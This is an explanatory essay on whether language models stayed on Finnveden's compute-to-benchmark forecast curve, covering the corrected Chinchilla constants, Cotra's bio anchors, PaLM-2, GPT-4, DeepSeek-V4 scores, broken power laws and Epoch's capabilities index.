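Finnveden's constants came from one of three methods in the Chinchilla paper, and that method had errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of the paper's graphs and fitted the formula again. They found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. DeepMind had also rounded the exponent on data from 0.2849 to 0.28, which sounds harmless but inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The published constants recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, even though DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20. The corrected fit recommends about 20, in agreement with the paper's other two methods:

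L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 × N^(−0.3478) + 2085.43 × D^(−0.3658)

With these constants, PaLM's reducible loss drops from 0.234 to about 0.133, but its total loss hardly changes because the floor rises from 1.69 to 1.82. The least compute needed to match PaLM is now about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the earlier figure, using a model with about 116 billion parameters trained on 2.1 trillion tokens. PaLM then moves back by only about 0.25 OOM. Correcting the rounding alone would give 9 × 10^23 FLOP, so the early stop matters more.

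Finnveden would have to refit his curves to find the new 90% point. If that point moved by the same factor as PaLM, it would be at about 10^27 FLOP, still a tenth of the Kaplan figure.

The replication doesn't restore the 2020 agreement with Cotra's median either. On the Kaplan version of the graph, the 90% point corresponded to about 65 trillion parameters, within a factor of five of her median. On the Chinchilla version, it corresponds to about 0.7 trillion with the published constants, or 2 to 3 trillion with the corrected ones. Cotra's median is at least 100 times larger than either estimate. By Finnveden's reasoning in 2020, this is some evidence that her median was too high, although the new figures are still inside her very wide interval.

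### Would high scores mean human-level ability?

All this assumes that near-maximum scores would show something important. A natural language processing researcher who had helped build GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, challenged that assumption in a long exchange with Finnveden in December 2020.

The researcher's main point was that matching the human score on a benchmark is much easier than matching humans. People who label ambiguous questions out of context often disagree, which creates a "noise ceiling" above which scores don't distinguish a good model from a better one. A fine-tuned T5 model had already roughly matched people on SuperGLUE without having a transformative effect. The researcher argued that a human-level score on a benchmark with a low noise ceiling means that the humans are unreliable, not that the model is reliable.

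Finnveden replied that AI doesn't have to beat people at everything to matter. He pointed to chess, where computers beat the best players in the 1990s but teams of people and computers could still beat computers alone. Anyone who had waited for machines to be better in every situation would have been at least 20 years late. He also thought few-shot scores were harder to game than scores from fine-tuned models. If he learned that models would master dozens of benchmarks in 2022 instead of 2032, he would change his view of AI progress.

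They also disagreed about economic value. The researcher argued that many jobs depend on accountability and on judgement about unexpected cases. A journalist has to decide what is news, win the trust of sources and answer for mistakes, and nobody knows how to benchmark those skills. In customer service, the obstacle is that a model must take the right actions in a company's software as well as produce the right words. Once a company has made its systems simple enough for a model to operate, it could often let customers use a web page instead.

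Finnveden thought accountability would raise the required standard only a little, and that an error rate of 0.1% to 1% would be acceptable for many routine tasks. He expected connecting a model to other software to take less than a year once the model could handle ambiguous language. But he agreed that a model six orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3 couldn't do the work of journalists, managers or engineers as well as people do.

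Chinchilla brought forward the point at which models should nearly max out these tests, but Finnveden had never claimed that this lower-compute milestone was transformative AI. Cotra's anchor is meant to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI itself, but it relies on much more speculative assumptions about brains and horizons.

### How the brain-based forecast has fared

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander judged that Cotra had been right about the importance of compute, but that her 2050s date no longer seemed plausible. By then most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 in 2022.

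Alexander attributed most of the error to algorithmic progress. He drew on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Epoch AI's data with the assumptions in Cotra's model and in Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to it. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, but they had assumed that algorithms would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the actual figure was about three times. Cotra had based her figure mainly on one study of image recognition and said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

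Over five years, that difference in growth compounds to a factor of about 230, or 2.4 OOM, which is almost exactly what Finnveden's Chinchilla rerun added to the anchor's median. Someone who updated only the anchor in 2022 would have moved their forecast later and missed a similar shift in the other direction from faster progress in algorithms. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it predicted artificial general intelligence in 2030.

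Alexander also argued that AI progress had already ruled out the shortest horizon, because models could do most tasks that take people seconds, and were approaching tasks that take a day, without being generally intelligent. This argument is less convincing because Cotra's horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model helped, can be much shorter than the tasks the model eventually performs. She had noted that her estimates might be too high because skills learned over short horizons could carry over to longer ones.

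## Did later models stay on the trend?

Finnveden repeated the check on 30 May 2023, after Google released PaLM-2 and OpenAI released GPT-4. This time he fitted the curves to PaLM as well as the GPT-3 models, and drew them on the Chinchilla version of his graph. On average, both new models were close to the curve, but he knew much less about them than about PaLM.

### PaLM-2

Google had not said how large PaLM-2 was or how much text it was trained on, so Finnveden relied on leaked figures that CNBC had reported, 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens. That is about 11 tokens per parameter, roughly half of what the Chinchilla scaling laws recommend. He therefore used two estimates, 3.9 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, of the compute that a model with the recommended ratio would need to match PaLM-2.

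Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives two models to compare with PaLM-2. A model trained on 3.6 trillion tokens would have 180 billion parameters and take 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. PaLM-2 used the same amount of text and was larger, so it should be at least as good. A model with PaLM-2's 340 billion parameters would use 6.8 trillion tokens and take 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. PaLM-2 had fewer tokens, so it should be no better than this second model. The leaked figures themselves give 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP, midway between the two on a logarithmic scale, and Finnveden used this when he needed a single number. The corrected Chinchilla constants give almost the same answer, 7.2 × 10^24.

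Google also changed the test by publishing one-shot scores, for which the prompt contains a single solved example. Finnveden therefore redrew the graph with one-shot scores for both GPT-3 and PaLM. These are generally lower than few-shot scores.

Finnveden found that his 2022 comments on PaLM applied about equally well to PaLM-2, with SuperGLUE above its curve and cloze, Winograd and question answering below theirs. He suggested this might be because the GPT-3 models still dominated the fit and PaLM-2 was much like PaLM. If so, the similar result is weak evidence about whether the curves hold for other kinds of model.

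The average was slightly above the curve at the lower compute estimate and slightly below it at the higher one. These estimates differed by a factor of 3.6, and the graph was too coarse to show which was right, so "on trend" could only mean close to the curve within that margin.

### GPT-4

Finnveden used Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4's training compute and assumed that OpenAI had split it between model size and training data in Chinchilla-optimal proportions. OpenAI's technical report covered only four of the more than 20 benchmarks on his graph.

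| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4's position |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (challenge set) | Grade-school science questions | Above the curve |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible ending for an everyday scene | On the curve |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | Below the curve |
| DROP | Reading comprehension with arithmetic | Below the curve |
| **Average** | | **On the curve** |

Each curve was now based on a single benchmark, so it was noisier than the category curves. Finnveden also thought GPT-4 should have done better than its compute implied, since OpenAI had better algorithms than in 2020 and had fine-tuned the model. He had made the same allowance for PaLM. As with PaLM, he concluded that GPT-4 was perhaps slightly below trend, but he called this a "very noisy extrapolation" from four nearly saturated benchmarks.

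One reader concluded from the GPT-4 graph that models were less than 2 orders of magnitude (OOM) of compute from 95%. Finnveden preferred to use the graph with only GPT-3 and PaLM for such estimates, because it had many more benchmarks and used few-shot scores throughout. On that graph, 90% was about 1 OOM away and 95% was about 3. Going from 90% to 95% would therefore take another hundredfold increase in compute, because of the S-shaped curve he had chosen.

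Another commenter expected developers to start training on images and video as well as text. If a model learns less from a token of video than from a token of text, reaching a given text score takes more compute. The model also learns skills that these benchmarks don't measure.

### Sigmoids or broken power laws?

A third commenter objected to the curves themselves, arguing that sigmoids don't extrapolate neural network performance accurately. He recommended a formula from Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*:

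y = a + b·x^(−c₀) × ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

Here y is a measure of performance, such as the error rate, and x is whatever the developer scales up, such as compute. On logarithmic axes, the formula is a series of straight lines (ordinary power laws) joined by smooth bends, called breaks. The product has one factor for each break.

The constant a is the limit that y approaches at infinite scale, b sets the starting height, and c₀ sets the first slope. Break i happens around x = dᵢ. When x is far below dᵢ, the break's factor is close to 1 and has almost no effect. When x is far above dᵢ, the factor behaves like (x/dᵢ)^(−cᵢ), so the slope has changed by cᵢ. The constant fᵢ sets how gradual the bend is. With no breaks, the formula is a power law plus a constant.

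Finnveden's sigmoid turns out to be a special case. On his normalised scale, random guessing has an error of 1 and a perfect model has an error of 0. With one break and a flat start (a = 0, b = 1, c₀ = 0), the formula becomes:

error = (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁·f₁)

If c₁·f₁ = 1, this is exactly a sigmoid in the logarithm of x. In a sigmoid, the rate at which a model first improves on random guessing also determines the rate at which it approaches the maximum. The broken power law lets the two rates differ. Finnveden reached much the same reading after skimming the paper, and thought it plausible that early progress is little help in predicting how fast models approach the maximum.

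However, he doubted he could use the formula, because his data were too noisy to extrapolate a line from the last few points. A broken power law with one break has six constants, compared with two for each of his sigmoids, and he had data from only nine models. As a compromise, he suggested fitting a separate power law to the points above about 50%.

The evidence for the formula is good but indirect. Caballero and colleagues fitted it and four older formulas to results at smaller scales, then compared their predictions for larger scales. Theirs was the most accurate on 75% of language tasks and 69% of image classification tasks, where scale meant the size of the training dataset. None of the older formulas was a plain sigmoid. One becomes a sigmoid when one of its constants equals 1, and it was the most accurate on none of the language tasks. But it has more free constants than Finnveden's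 curves, so it could have overfitted where a simpler sigmoid would not.

Caballero and colleagues also showed accurate predictions at scales more than 10 times larger than those they had fitted, while Finnveden's 90% point was about 200 times PaLM's compute. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) accepts that broken power laws predict reasonably well across many tasks, but treats all such extrapolations as inherently uncertain. It criticises methods that produce one best curve with no range around it, and Finnveden's sigmoids also lack a range.

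### Base models in 2026

On Finnveden's curve, the average reaches 90% at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Testing this requires base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) whose developers publish both the training compute and the scores on these old benchmarks. The leading American companies publish little about compute, but the Chinese company DeepSeek publishes enough to calculate it.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, that comes to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion training tokens, which gives 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as PaLM four years earlier.

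A successor, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), is harder to place on the trend because it activates 8 billion parameters while reading a prompt and 16 billion while writing. Its 45 trillion training tokens therefore imply between 2.2 and 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute.

| Base model | Training compute (FLOP) | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 79.3% (0.72) | 77.7% (0.57) | 71.2% |
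| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | 85.7% (0.81) | 79.5% (0.60) | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2–4.3 × 10^24 | 87.2% (0.83) | Not reported | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 88.0% (0.84) | 81.5% (0.64) | 85.6% |

The figures in brackets are normalised with Finnveden's assumed maximum scores. The DeepSeek models' scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande are zero-shot (with no solved examples in the prompt), while GPT-3's are few-shot. None of the reports includes PIQA, a test of everyday physics from Finnveden's common sense category.

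V4-Pro used about a fiftieth of the compute at Finnveden's 90% point, so its scores can't test that forecast directly. They do allow a rough check lower on the curve. If 95% takes a hundred times the compute of 90%, the same S-curve is at roughly 80% at V4-Pro's compute. V4-Pro averages 0.74 on the two benchmarks with normalised scores, which is below the curve, but both benchmarks are in categories where PaLM had already fallen short.

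V4-Flash makes the forecast look worse. The review of Cotra's forecast put algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, or a factor of about 80 over the four years since PaLM. V4-Flash should then perform like a PaLM-style model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is not far short of the 90% point. Its scores of 0.81 and 0.60 are well below that level. Evidently, either better training methods have not raised these scores as much as others, or the assumed maximum scores are too high.

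The comparison between V4-Flash and V4-Pro is cleaner, because DeepSeek trained them in much the same way and tested them identically. With 3.9 times the compute, V4-Pro gained 2.3 points on HellaSwag, 2.0 on WinoGrande and 2.8 on TriviaQA. On DROP it gained 0.1 (88.7 against 88.6), which DeepSeek counts as no difference. If the gains continued in a straight line, HellaSwag would reach a normalised 0.9 at a little over 10^26 FLOP, but WinoGrande would need nearly 4 more orders of magnitude. A line through two models is not very reliable, but it shows how much the date of "90%" depends on which benchmarks are averaged.

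### What else could explain the scores

DeepSeek's two reports show how much the prompt matters. The first gives V4-Flash a score of 82.6% on AGIEval, a set of exam questions, with no solved examples in the prompt, and the second gives it 83.9% with three to five. That 1.3-point difference is more than half of what V4-Pro gained on HellaSwag from nearly four times the compute.

The prompt probably doesn't explain the low WinoGrande scores. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), another large base model scored 90.1% on HellaSwag but 80.8% on WinoGrande with five solved examples, which is within the range of the DeepSeek models' scores.

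Wrong official answers alone can't keep models near 80% on WinoGrande either, since people score 94%. PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4 also scored below the curve on pronoun tasks, which makes this the most consistent error in the forecast. A broken power law could fit these results, with slower progress in the upper half than the early gains suggested.

Contamination would have the opposite effect. HellaSwag, WinoGrande, TriviaQA and DROP have been public since 2019 or earlier, so copies of their questions may be in the training text. If a model memorised answers, its scores would overstate its general ability, and the true shortfall would be larger.

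Training data have also changed in ways that a FLOP count doesn't measure. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek filtered out low-quality machine translations and text from weaker models, and included one multimodal token for every seven tokens of plain text. The commenter who warned about images in 2023 was right about the direction of training, although the effect on these benchmarks is hard to isolate. V4-Pro also saw about 670 tokens per active parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20, and its inactive parameters add ability that the formula doesn't count, so its 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP isn't quite the same quantity as the compute on Finnveden's axis.

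### Can researchers predict scores from compute or loss?

Most recent research concerns the second step of Finnveden's method, from loss to scores, and the results are mixed.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how task performance changes with training loss. After a suitable transformation, performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. This fits Finnveden's finding that the average stayed on the curve while about half the individual categories missed it.

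The training data seem to matter most. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) changed one ingredient at a time, such as the data or the architecture, and retrained the models from scratch. A model's loss on its training text predicted its loss on other tests through a power law, and the choice of training data determined which power law applied. The paper measured loss on the tests instead of the percentage of correct answers, so it doesn't show how test loss translates into benchmark scores.

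*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, concludes that loss tracks ability as long as the training data stay the same, even if the model's size, architecture or vocabulary changes. The eight GPT-3 models shared the same training data, but PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4 were trained on different data, so Finnveden was using the link between loss and scores where it is least reliable.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4.1-Flash predicted the company's private documents, code and academic material better than V4-Pro did, but it scored lower on HellaSwag and DROP. DeepSeek had changed the training data between the two models.

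*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests prediction within a single training run, where the data stay fixed. The researchers used results from the first 80,000 training steps to predict accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times the compute. They compared forecasts based on loss, compute and other measures they call proxy metrics. In one fit, a curve based on loss on a web-text dataset had a root-mean-square error of 0.13. They also cite earlier work in which models with identical training loss differed substantially on downstream tasks.

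*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a formula that predicts accuracy directly from training FLOP, without estimating loss first, and reports predictable scaling on several popular benchmarks. It also adjusts for the ratio of tokens to parameters, which Finnveden handled through the Chinchilla formula. A direct formula avoids compounding the errors of predicting loss and then accuracy, but it still needs a consistent series of models.

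*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) studied a problem closer to Finnveden's, since its models came from many developers. It compared six methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard, using older results to predict newer ones. Each method used training compute or release date to predict benchmark scores, either directly or through an intermediate measure of general ability. That measure was either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, or the main statistical factor behind scores on many benchmarks.

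The direct methods still used sigmoids, the shape that the commenter rejected in 2023. One of the more accurate methods predicted Elo from release date, then the benchmark score from Elo, without using compute. This helps forecasters because every model has a public release date, but few have a published compute figure.

### From single benchmarks to an index

Developers are gradually dropping the tests on Finnveden's graph. DeepSeek reported WinoGrande and TriviaQA scores for V4 but left both out for V4.1-Flash a few months later. Epoch AI introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2025 in response to benchmark saturation. The *Epoch Impact Report 2025* explains that the index combines at least four scores for each model, from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks. Models don't all need scores on the same tests, so Epoch can add hard new ones and still compare new models with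 old ones.

The index separates models that are barely distinguishable on Finnveden's graph. Epoch AI scores the largest PaLM-2 at 115 and the original GPT-4 at 126, although their uncertainty ranges overlap. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had further training after its base model, scores 149. The base model scored less than four points above GPT-3 on WinoGrande.

In September 2026 Epoch fitted straight lines to the scores of models that had set a record on the index when they came out. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the record rose by about 6 points a year. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Extending the earlier line gives about 144 for June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162. The newer line reaches 170 at the end of 2026, with a 90% prediction interval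 of 166 to 176.

Epoch plots these lines against release date, so they combine the effects of larger training runs, better algorithms and the switch to reasoning. They can't show how much compute a given score requires, or what would happen if spending on compute stopped growing.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI's paper on the method behind the index, combines capability scores with estimates of training compute to separate these effects. It finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a requirement of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would fall to about 1.4 × 10^25 within two years, which is less than Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. The DeepSeek scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande do not show a reduction that large.
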